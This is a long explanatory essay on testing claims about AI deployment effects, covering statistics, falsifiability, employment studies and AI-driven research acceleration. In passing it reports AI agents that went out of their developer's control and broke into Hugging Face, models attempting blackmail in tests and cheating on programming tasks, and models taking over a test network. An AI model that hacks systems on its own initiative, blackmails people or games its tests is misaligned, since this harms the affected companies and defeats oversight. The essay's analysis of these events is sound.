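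Estimating the rate of a rare harm requires a very large amount of deployment data. In the United States, about one person dies per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet of self-driving cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate is lower. Seven million miles can reveal a difference in minor crashes but provides almost no evidence about deaths.

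Counts of AI incidents usually have no denominator, and the numerator may depend on what companies disclose. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the state's lawsuit, filed on 16 November 2026, alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but had told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the allegation is right, anyone who relied on public reports would have missed about two thirds of the incidents. A rise in the public count next year could mean that agents had become more dangerous, that companies were running more of them, or that companies were disclosing more incidents.

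### Much more code, fewer extra releases

A rate measured among people who use AI does not show what they would have done without it. Randomized trials of software developers measure this directly, but researchers who only have records of ordinary work need another way to estimate it.

A common method is to compare changes over time in two groups. Suppose developers who start using an AI tool go from 20 code changes a month to 36, while similar developers without the tool go from 20 to 26. A simple before-and-after comparison would credit AI with 16 extra changes. But the second group suggests that 6 of these would have happened anyway, which leaves

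(36 − 20) − (26 − 20) = 10.

The users made 36 changes instead of an expected 26, so the estimated effect is 38%, not 80%.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the tool. That assumption fails if developers tend to adopt AI just as they start a big new project, when they would have written more code anyway. Researchers can check whether the two groups followed parallel trends before anyone adopted the tool. The comparison is suspect if they did not and more convincing if they did, though the groups could still have diverged later for another reason.

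The measured effect of AI also depends on which outcome is chosen. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

At the highest estimate, activity was 2.8 times what it would otherwise have been and releases were 1.3 times, so there was more than twice as much activity for each release. Some of the additional code may have gone into larger releases, and some may never have reached users. Checking could also be a bottleneck, because somebody has to read and correct AI-written code before it goes out. METR's finding that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic tests makes this plausible.

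Downloads are an imperfect measure of value. A new version that fixes a security flaw may help existing users a great deal without attracting new ones. The flat downloads do not show that the additional code was worthless, but they count against the claim that AI has led people to use much more software. Someone who had seen only the 180% figure could easily have believed that claim.

Schwartz and Waters describe a similar case from a study of office work. Observers found that employees with generative AI took on more kinds of work, handled several AI-assisted tasks at once, and felt their days had become more intense and fragmented. A count of completed tasks could show a productivity gain without showing the strain on the employees.

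### Young workers and total employment

AI's effect on its users may not show up in totals for a whole market. If AI helps one company finish an app sooner, the company may gain customers only because a competitor loses them. A study of the company would find a real benefit, but total app sales would be unchanged.

Employment is one of the most closely watched aggregate measures. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford have been following young American workers in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. In an August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which may seem surprising given such a large gap.

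An employment gap between two groups can appear even when no jobs have disappeared, so it does not measure total job losses. If 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten move from the exposed group to the other, the exposed group will have 90 people and the other 110. Employment is then 18% lower in the exposed group, although everybody still has a job. The comparison counts each move twice, as a loss in the exposed group and a gain in the other. To estimate total job losses, researchers would have to follow the people who never got an exposed job and find out whether they were working elsewhere.

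It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Remote work is another possible explanation. Many of the occupations most exposed to AI involve working at a computer, so people can do them from home. Beginners may be harder to train remotely, so companies that switched to remote work may have preferred experienced staff. Higher interest rates and a correction after heavy hiring during the pandemic could also have reduced recruitment in technology companies.

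### Deciding whether AI was the cause

Epidemiologists have long had to judge causes without experiments, since nobody could ethically assign people to smoke. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal: its strength, its consistency across studies, its specificity, its timing, whether a larger dose has a larger effect, whether the explanation is plausible, whether it fits other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. He thought that none of them could prove causation, and that people should use them to judge whether another explanation was at least as likely, rather than add them up as a checklist.

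Timing is the simplest test to apply. A cause has to come before its effect, so ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, could not have caused a fall in hiring that began in 2021. The relevant date is when employers started using AI, which may be long after a model's release. Timing that fits is still weak evidence if other things changed at the same time, as in 2022, when American interest rates also rose sharply.

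Evidence that AI caused an effect is stronger when the effect grows with AI use. If AI reduces hiring, companies that use it more should generally cut hiring more. But this does not help when another possible cause also increases with AI use. Occupations with more exposure to AI may also have more remote work, so either could produce the same pattern. The jump in reported security flaws after the restricted release of Mythos Preview has a similar problem, since heavier use of the model also meant more spending on the search for flaws.

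Researchers can separate two causes by looking for groups in which they predict different things. For young workers, the predictions would be roughly these:

| Type of job | If only AI reduced hiring | If only remote work reduced hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed to AI, done remotely | Falls | Falls |
| Exposed to AI, done on site | Falls | Little change |
| Not exposed to AI, done remotely | Little change | Falls |

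Researchers cannot distinguish the explanations by studying only jobs in the top row, however many they include. The first version of the Stanford study, published in 2025, reported that its main result held when the researchers excluded occupations suited to remote work, which leaves jobs like those in the second row. This is good evidence that remote work is not the whole explanation, but it may still have widened the gap in jobs where both causes were present.

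A randomized experiment would be better still, but where random assignment is impossible, an accident can sometimes replace it. If an outage cut off some companies from an AI system for reasons unrelated to their business, and their output fell compared with that of similar companies, remote work or interest rates would be unlikely to explain the drop. A short outage would provide little evidence about hiring, though, because companies take longer to change their staffing.

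### When a capability has had an effect

Someone who claims that an AI capability has had an effect should name the outcome that changed and show that people were using the system where and when it changed. They should then estimate what would have happened without the system and explain why the most plausible other causes do not account for the difference. If the claim is about the total effect, the estimate has to include people who did not use the system but may have gained or lost because of it.

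A single case can meet this standard without a comparison group if the records trace each step from the system's actions to the result. The Hugging Face break-in meets it because the logs connect the agents' datasets and stolen credentials to what happened on the company's servers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang also provide good evidence that AI has increased coding activity, but their results do not support the claim that people therefore use more software. Whether AI has reduced the total number of jobs for young people is unresolved.

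Companies might also stop hiring beginners because they expect AI to do the work soon, even if current systems cannot. AI would then have affected employment, but the fall in hiring would not be evidence that it can do the work. Researchers would have to check whether, at the companies that cut hiring, an AI system now does the work, the remaining staff have taken it on, or nobody does it.

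## Whether a claim about deployment can be shown false

A prediction that AI will replace beginners cannot be shown false if it has no date and no number, so an employer can go on believing it for years, whatever the systems do. The claim "Some AI agent will one day break into a company without anyone directing it" was also impossible to refute, because a search that found nothing would have shown only that it had not happened yet, or that people had looked in the wrong place. The break-in at Hugging Face then confirmed it with a single case. An auditor could refute the claim "This agent goes beyond its instructions in at least 5% of the jobs it does this year" if a sample of those jobs showed a lower rate.

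### Claims that no search can refute

In logic, a claim that something happens at least once is an existential claim. If it has no limits of place or time, refuting it would mean examining every system everywhere, forever. The sceptic's denial, "No AI agent will ever do this", is a universal claim, which a single case would refute but no number of years without a case could prove. The sceptic's claim is therefore easier to refute, but this does not make it more likely to be true, just as "All swans are white" was easy to refute and was false.

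A claim that something will happen at least once becomes testable when it specifies a place and a deadline. If someone predicts that an AI agent will break into one of 2,000 named companies by the end of 2027, investigators can check those companies in 2028.

A claim that something happens can be confirmed without showing how often it happens. Bengio and colleagues report many documented cases of criminals using AI-generated content for scams, fraud and blackmail, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

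### What a testable claim rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) thought that a scientific theory must rule out some observation that people could make. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how far the sun would shift the apparent positions of stars near it, and Newton's theory predicted a different amount. When Arthur Eddington measured the shift during an eclipse in 1919, at least one of the theories had to fail. Popper thought that no observation could show Freud's psychoanalysis to be false. If one man throws a child into the water to drown it and another jumps in to save it, a psychoanalyst can say that a repressed desire drove the first man and that the second had redirected the same desire.

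Popper wanted people to decide what would refute a claim before they looked at the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* quotes his rule that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". He did not, however, consider untestable claims false or meaningless. Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the sun made no refutable predictions at first, but astronomers later found ways to test it.

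A claim about a percentage particularly needs such a rule, because no sample strictly contradicts it. Suppose the auditor picks 200 of the agent's jobs at random. Even if none of them contains a violation, the true rate could still be 5%. But at that rate, a sample of 200 would include four or fewer jobs with violations only 2.6% of the time, so the auditor might decide in advance to reject the claim if that happens. A sample of fewer than 59 jobs would be too small to reject the claim at the usual 95% standard, even if it contained no violations.

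### Deciding which assumption failed

A failed prediction rarely shows which belief was wrong, because people always test a theory together with other assumptions. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. If a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, the absence of O shows only that T or A is false.

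For example, someone may predict that because a model can take over company networks, there will be reports of such attacks next year. This assumes that criminals can get the model and want to use it this way, that no safeguard stops them, and that victims notice and report the attacks. If no reports appear, any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Popper accepted that scientists may save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, as long as the change leads to new predictions that could fail. In the early 19th century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's laws predicted. They supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 found Neptune. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the predictions, and astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain it. They never found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually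 accounted for the orbit. Both explanations were legitimate because each predicted where astronomers should find a planet.

Popper contrasted this with Marxism. In his account, Marxists predicted that capitalism would destroy itself, starting in the most developed economies. When this did not happen, they could blame counter-revolutionaries without specifying what these people had done or what to expect next. Popper called such an explanation ad hoc because it protects the theory without adding a new prediction.

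A claim can also survive a test without gaining much support. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo argues that a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any error in the claim. Suppose the auditor finds five violations in 200 jobs, so the claim of "at least 5%" narrowly survives. If the true rate were 1%, the auditor would have rejected the claim with a probability of 95%, so its survival is good evidence that the rate is above 1%. If the true rate were 4%, the probability of rejection would have been only about 10%, so the claim's survival is almost no evidence that the rate is 5% rather than 4%.

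Someone also has to decide what counts as contradicting the claim. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Researchers follow agreed rules to accept a statement such as "this happened here", and they can reopen the question later. In deployment, they may have to decide whether a person directed an attack or only started the agents. If a claimant and a sceptic don't agree on this, they can read the same logs and each conclude that they were right.

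### Four common explanations for a missing effect

When a predicted effect does not appear, people tend to say that adoption is slow, that safeguards worked, that the effect occurred but nobody noticed, or that the next model will produce it. Any of these may be true, but each is an auxiliary assumption, so anyone who relies on one needs some evidence for it besides the missing effect.

Slow adoption is a good explanation for a small overall effect when the claim was about what a system can do for its users and few people use it. Suppose a tool is said to double the output of programmers who use it, and 10% of programmers do. If the claim is true and the users are otherwise typical, total output should rise by 10%. Slow adoption then explains why total output did not double, but if output rose by only 2%, the claimed effect on users is probably wrong. Anyone who offers this explanation needs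 independent usage figures and evidence of the effect among people who use the tool.

Adoption also differs between places, which allows another test. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%. If an effect is missing because adoption is slow, the effect should appear first where adoption is high. Weekly use of a chatbot is only a rough guide, though, since most users may never use it for the task in question.

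The claim that safeguards prevented a harm is most convincing when there is a record of what they stopped. The harm should also be more common where the safeguards are missing, such as among people who run stolen models or models that anyone can download and modify. The Hugging Face break-in is some evidence of this kind, because the agents that carried it out were running without the public safeguards. If the harm is just as rare without safeguards, something else must explain why it is rare. Counting blocked attempts can overstate the safeguards' effect, because many of those attempts might have failed anyway. If a developer blocks 40 attempts, and similar attempts succeed a quarter of the time in tests without safeguards, the safeguards probably prevented about ten successes.

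Events can go unnoticed even when nobody is trying to hide them. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives figures for American roads of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. Estimates that allow for under-reporting are 103 injuries and 382 crashes, so about a quarter of injuries and half of all crashes may be missing from the records. Break-ins by capable attackers are probably harder to notice than car crashes.

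Someone who claims that events went unnoticed should estimate the detection probability, the chance that an event is noticed and reported if it happens. They can stage some events and count how many the investigators find, or they can compare two independent lists of real events. Suppose an insurer knows of 12 break-ins, a government agency knows of 10, and 4 are on both lists. The insurer has found 4 of the agency's 10, or 40%. If it finds the same share of all break-ins, there were about 12 / 0.4 = 30. This estimate is too low if conspicuous cases are more likely to appear on both lists. It can't be calculated if both lists are empty, and then only staged events will help.

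If a prediction about the current model fails, "the next model will do it" is a new prediction and doesn't change that failure. The new prediction is reasonable if the claimant can show what stopped the current model and that newer models are getting better at overcoming that obstacle. For example, records might show agents breaking into networks but losing track of their goal after several hours. The claimant should then name a test result that would indicate the obstacle is gone, and a date by which the predicted effect should follow. If a model reaches that result and people use it, but the effect doesn't occur by that date, another appeal to the next model is ad hoc.

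These explanations make a claim hardest to show false when people use them in turn. Someone who blames slow adoption one year, safeguards the next and poor detection the year after can defend a claim indefinitely, even though each explanation sounds reasonable at the time.

### Sceptics who move the bar

A sceptic can make the same mistake in reverse by demanding something harder after each success. Suppose someone said that no AI system could take over a network with modern defences, and then learned that two models had done it on AISI's "Zero Energy". The sceptic might reply that no security team was fighting back. This is a real difference, but the original claim did not include that condition, so it was false as worded. The sceptic should admit this and make a new claim that can also be shown false, such as "In 2027, no model will take over this network in more than 2 of 20 attempts against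 a security team that is watching it."

The objection that a model had memorised the answers is legitimate because it implies that the model will do worse on new questions. If the model scores equally well on unpublished questions, the objection fails. The objection that the model was not really reasoning is legitimate only if the sceptic can describe a task that requires real reasoning and would accept success on it as evidence of reasoning.

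People can also have good reasons to raise the standard for general intelligence. Many once thought that a computer would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they concluded that chess did not require it. They had learned something about chess, and it would have been silly to call Deep Blue generally intelligent just because it met an earlier definition. But someone who has made this discovery about several tasks should be less confident that the next one requires general intelligence.

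### What silence shows

A lack of reports is stronger evidence against a claim when people would have been more likely to notice the events. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 companies, and somebody claims that AI agents acting without human direction now break into an average of ten of them a year. A year passes without any reports.

Let λ be the average number of events a year and d the detection probability. If the events occur independently and investigators notice each one with probability d, the number they notice follows a Poisson distribution with mean λd. The chance that they notice none is

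P(silence | claim true) = e^(−λd).

Let p be the probability that someone gave the claim before the year began. Assume that if the claim is false there are no such break-ins, and that nobody reports one by mistake. Silence is then certain if the claim is false, and Bayes' rule gives the probability after a silent year:

p × e^(−λd) / (p × e^(−λd) + 1 − p).

For ten expected events and even odds at the start, this gives:

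| Detection probability | Reports expected if the claim is true | Chance of silence if the claim is true | Probability of the claim after a silent year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 82% | 45% |
| 10% | 1 | 37% | 27% |
| 30% | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 5 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

A year with no detections is very weak evidence against the claim if the detection rate is 2%, but nearly conclusive if the rate is 50%. How confident someone should be afterward also depends on how confident they were at the start. Someone who was 90% sure of the claim should still be 77% sure after such a year if the detection rate is 10%, but only 6% sure if it is 50%.

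Silence also counts less against a more modest claim. If the claim had been one break-in a year instead of ten, a silent year at 50% detection would lower its probability only from 50% to 38%. People who say "this is happening all the time" run a greater risk of being shown wrong than people who say "this happens occasionally", so they deserve more credit if they turn out to be right.

The formula can be badly wrong if the same cause hides all the events. If one company holds all the relevant records and is equally likely to publish everything or nothing, the average detection probability is 50%, as in the last row of the table. But the chance of silence is slightly over 50% even if the claim is true, because the company may be publishing nothing, so the probability of the claim falls only to 33%. A second, independent source of reports can therefore be much more useful than a more thorough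 search of the same records.

If investigators wrongly identify an average of one attack a year whether or not the claim is true, a year without reports becomes less likely in both cases by the same factor, so it counts against the claim as much as before. But reports become weaker evidence for it. At 50% detection, the insurer should expect six reports a year if the claim is true and one if it is false, so a single unverified report would be evidence against the claim.

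This calculation can also include explanations for a missing effect, if people assign them probabilities beforehand. Suppose the claim is that agents would break into ten companies a year unless safeguards stopped them, and the claimant says in January that there is a 20% chance of safeguards stopping every attack. This exception protects the claim, but only by an amount the claimant has stated in advance. If the claim is true and half of break-ins are detected, the chance of detecting none all year is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.007, or about 21%. A year with no detected break-ins would therefore lower the probability of the claim from 50% to 17%. Without the exception, it would fall to 0.7%.

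### 275 million miles without a death

Sometimes the evidence somebody wants is that something hasn't happened. For example, a company that says its self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers would like to point to a long record without deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated how long that record would have to be.

In 2013, Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Let R be the probability that a car drives one mile without a death. For confidence C, the number of miles the cars need to drive without a death is

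n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

At the human death rate, R is 1 − 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, n is about 3.0 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. This calculation is the rule of three with the exact death rate instead of one per 100 million miles.

A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers is even harder. If their true death rate were 20% lower, Kalra and Paddock calculate that they would need about 5 billion miles to have an even chance of demonstrating it at 95% confidence, and about 11 billion to have an 80% chance. Smaller differences take more evidence to show, and for a 5% improvement the figure is 215 billion.

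Driverless Future, a commentary site, objects that the RAND report should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. This is fair because the formula treats failures as independent. The site's figures are 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes. Counting crashes would raise the required distance by about 9%, to roughly 300 million miles, which leaves the conclusion unchanged.

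More common outcomes are easier to test. By the same formula, a company would need only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its injury rate is no higher than the reported human rate. Using this result as evidence about deaths requires another auxiliary assumption, that cars which injure fewer people probably also kill fewer. This assumption could be wrong, because a car might avoid most minor collisions and still fail in rare situations at high speed.

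The death rate from human driving also changes over time. It was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, so a car that matched the drivers of 1994 would be much more dangerous than the drivers of 2013. A claim that a car is "as safe as a human driver" therefore needs a date, and preferably a type of road.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove the cars safe through test drives before selling them, and they recommended simulations, pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. Their timings assumed a fleet of 100 cars, but 3,000 cars driven at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about five months. A company may therefore have to expose the public to the cars before it can test its safety claim. The miles also have to come from software similar enough to the current version, because otherwise the record may not apply to the cars now in use.

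By the same arithmetic, a company would need about 3 million tasks without serious harm to show with 95% confidence that an AI agent causes such harm in no more than one in a million tasks. If the company would detect only half of the cases, it would need about 6 million tasks with no detected harm.

### How much weight an unfalsifiable claim deserves

Some of the most serious claims about AI are very hard to test before the harm they predict happens. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue that such claims deserve little weight. They are replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's main thesis is that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these systems are powerful enough,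 they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

Barnett and colleagues want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to predict something about AI systems that already exist, not only about a future superintelligence, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it does not. Yudkowsky and Soares list behaviour that they think fits their theory, such as models attempting blackmail in tests or cheating on programming tasks. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do these things too, so the examples support a theory of human-like motives at least as well. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour tells us little, because developers train the models to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in homemade cookies is planning to poison the office, which is possible, but that alone is little reason to believe it.

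One reply is that evidence can count against a claim without refuting it. In Bayesian terms, an observation multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of that observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose friendly chatbots had an 80% chance of appearing if the alien-preferences theory is true and a 99% chance if it is false. Seeing them would lower the theory's probability from 50% to about 45%.

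The disagreement is then about those two probabilities. Barnett and colleagues think that if the theory were true, people would probably have caught AI systems plotting by now. Yudkowsky and Soares think that training would produce friendly conversation almost regardless of a system's real preferences. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so friendly chatbots are weak evidence against the theory and also weak evidence for the optimistic one. When two theories predict the same observations until the disaster either happens or does not, neither is more testable in the meantime. People can still judge which theory has better arguments and more plausible assumptions.

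Even so, the critics are right to object when someone is very confident in a claim that is hard to refute. A person who is 99% sure of a disaster presumably thinks they understand the process that leads to it, and should therefore be able to make some unusual predictions about its earlier stages. Someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance because nobody understands the process doesn't need to make such predictions. A 5% chance may still justify precautions if the loss would be great enough, so the objection is much weaker when applied to calls for caution.

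Bayesian reasoning also has a strict rule that limits excuses on every side. If E is an observation that may or may not occur, the probability of a hypothesis H beforehand must equal the average of its possible probabilities afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

If seeing evidence E would raise the probability of hypothesis H, not seeing it must lower that probability. In the insurer's case with 10% detection, there is a 32% chance of at least one report, which would make the claim certain, and a 68% chance of no reports, which would reduce its probability to 27%. The weighted average is 50%, the starting probability. Someone who would treat a case of AI plotting as strong support for the alien-preferences theory must treat the absence of such a case as at least weak evidence against the theory. An optimist who counts friendly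 chatbots as support must likewise lose some confidence when a model misbehaves.

Vague theories are hard to test because people can decide how probable the theory made a result after seeing it. Yudkowsky and Soares could make their theory more testable by predicting, for instance, that aims with no human counterpart will become more common as models improve, and by describing in advance what such an aim would look like. Their critics could also state in advance what result would change their minds.

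### A template for a claim that can fail

Most claims about deployment concern ordinary events over a few years, so leaving them vague is less excusable. Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and then working out what evidence it needs, because people who start with the available data tend to ask questions that cannot be answered with it. They also recommend deciding what to record before deployment, because information that was not recorded may be impossible to recover later.

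The insurer's claim could look like this:

| Part of the claim | What it has to settle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Which systems, users or organisations the claim covers | The 2,000 companies that the insurer covers |
| Threshold | What counts as an event, how many there will be, and what result refutes the claim | An average of ten break-ins a year in which no person chose the steps; finding at most one refutes it |
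| Deadline | When the events must happen, and how long to wait for late reports | Break-ins during 2027 that investigators find by 30 June 2028 |
| Detection method | Who looks, who decides doubtful cases, and what share of events they find | Outside investigators read the logs of every suspected break-in, and staged break-ins show that they find about half |
| Escapes given up | Which explanations the claimant will not use afterwards | Slow adoption, unnoticed events and later models; safeguards count only if records show at least ten blocked attempts that would probably have succeeded |

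The numbers in the threshold depend on the detection probability. If the claim is true and investigators find half of the break-ins, they should find about five, with only a 4% chance of finding one or none. The test would probably expose a gross exaggeration, since the chance of finding at most one is 91% if the true average is one break-in a year. It would often miss a smaller exaggeration, since that chance is only 29% if the true average is five.

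The insurer should also check how precise its detection figure is. If it stages 20 break-ins and the investigators find ten, the 95% interval for the detection probability is about 27% to 73%. If the true probability is 27%, the investigators have a 25% chance of finding at most one break-in even though the claim is true. The insurer would have to stage more break-ins or run the test for longer before it could trust a refutation.

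A sceptic can use the same table. Suppose the sceptic claims that such break-ins happen at most once a year on average, and agrees to give up that claim if investigators confirm three or more in a year. At 50% detection, the chance of confirming three or more is about 1% if the sceptic is right and 87% if the average is ten. If investigators confirm exactly two, neither claim is ruled out and they have to keep looking for another year.

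## A worked case: the claim that AI speeds up AI research

The idea that AI could speed up its own development predates most AI research. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", in which he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

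He also thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine in the twentieth century. That deadline passed without one, so the prediction was wrong. The explosion itself has not been tested yet, because it depends on a machine that nobody has built.

The argument has a gap, because a machine that can improve its successor may not set off an accelerating process. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of ability, and each gain makes possible another r times as large. If r is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, and the total never passes 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. If r is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Evidence that AI speeds up research today is evidence of a first gain, but we can infer almost nothing about r from it.

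*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, put numbers and dates on the idea. It expresses the speedup as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The leading company in the scenario reaches 1.5 in early 2026, roughly 2 by the end of that year and 3 in January 2027.

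These claims can be shown to be false because they name a quantity, a comparison and a date. In 2025 they rested on extrapolation and judgment, which justified measuring the effect but not concluding that research had sped up. They are also hard to check, because a company that uses AI everywhere does not know how fast its research would have gone without it.

### Making a training program faster

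Some parts of AI research are easy to score. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the speedup achieved by the company's models rose from about 3 times to about 52 times. This is strong evidence that newer models are much better at this task, but not that research has become 52 times faster.

If some part of a project takes up a share s of the total time, and AI makes that part k times faster, the whole project becomes

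1 / (1 − s + s/k)

times as fast. If running the training program takes up 10% of a project, making it 52 times faster speeds up the project by only 11%. Even if it takes up half, the project becomes just under twice as fast.

The measured gain also depends on how well optimised the starting code is. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, in 82 steps. METR had six AI models continue from the 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise, while GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Code that nobody has optimised probably contains many easy savings, and the volunteers had already found most of those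 in NanoGPT. Leading AI companies have also optimised much of their code, so these smaller figures may be a better guide to what AI can add there.

METR also asked whether the AI was worth its cost. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1% improvement. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the AI system is the cheaper choice. The estimated horizons for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, but an advantage of this kind of test is that it counts the computing power and failed ideas a company has to pay for.

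Anthropic also cites a benchmark in which models get the code and data behind a published paper and try to reproduce its results. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. Rerunning experiments is useful, but in these tasks someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

### Research that takes judgment

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) left more of those choices to the AI. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from unpublished papers, so they could not have memorised the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

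The study is good evidence that agents can do the engineering for a research project without producing research that experts accept, but two rejections are too few to establish how often they fail. With zero successes in two attempts, the success rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. The judges had also worked on the same questions, which made them well informed but perhaps inclined to prefer their own approach.

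METR's November 2026 update to its time-horizon tasks, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tests of judgment, such as designing an evaluation for AI systems. Accounts differ on whether the evaluations that AI designed were useless or "borderline-useful". Neither description supports the claim that AI can do this work alone. But the difference matters for speed, because a researcher might be able to fix a borderline-useful design faster than starting from nothing, while a useless one would only take time to read. The share of designs that researchers went on to use, and the time they spent repairing them, would be more informative.

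### What agents finish at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published the most detailed data on how AI agents perform in a company's own research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, an AI classifier went through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A November update with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), gives these rates for tasks that agents completed on their own:

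| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are real tasks with a known total, so they support the claim that agents now finish a larger share of the work that OpenAI's researchers give them, but they don't show how much of the change comes from better models. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running and serving models. If a researcher hands over equal numbers of both, agents succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grows to 80% of the tasks, the rate rises to 68% with exactly the same model. OpenAI acknowledges that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026). The success rate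 could also understate the models' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as they come to trust the agents. OpenAI could test how much the models improved by giving the October model a sample of the March tasks.

Researchers are using agents more. In October the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, up from 0.5 in May. But these figures measure what goes into research rather than what comes out of it. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) points out that more activity does not establish faster scientific progress.

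OpenAI's measure of results has changed much less. On its internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site ixbt.com in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is 17% higher than Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two figures cover different periods. An effect may take months to appear, because researchers have to put an idea into a new model before it can raise a score. Still, if progress rose in proportion to the use of agents, we would expect a far larger increase.

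OpenAI also asked researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with all the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) One researcher had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety still credited people with every idea they named.

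Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model announced in September, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Google adds that some parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. Google has also published success rates by task length, but for only one period, so outsiders cannot tell how fast its agents are improving.

### How much faster researchers think they are

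Staff at AI companies often report very large productivity gains from using AI. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, people who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, the average reported for Claude Mythos 5 was about half that.

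A twelvefold gain is hard to believe for a whole job. By the formula above, AI would have to eliminate at least 11/12, or 92%, of the time the work used to take, including time spent reading, in meetings and waiting for experiments. People may instead have been thinking of the tasks AI helps with most, or counting work they would not otherwise have done.

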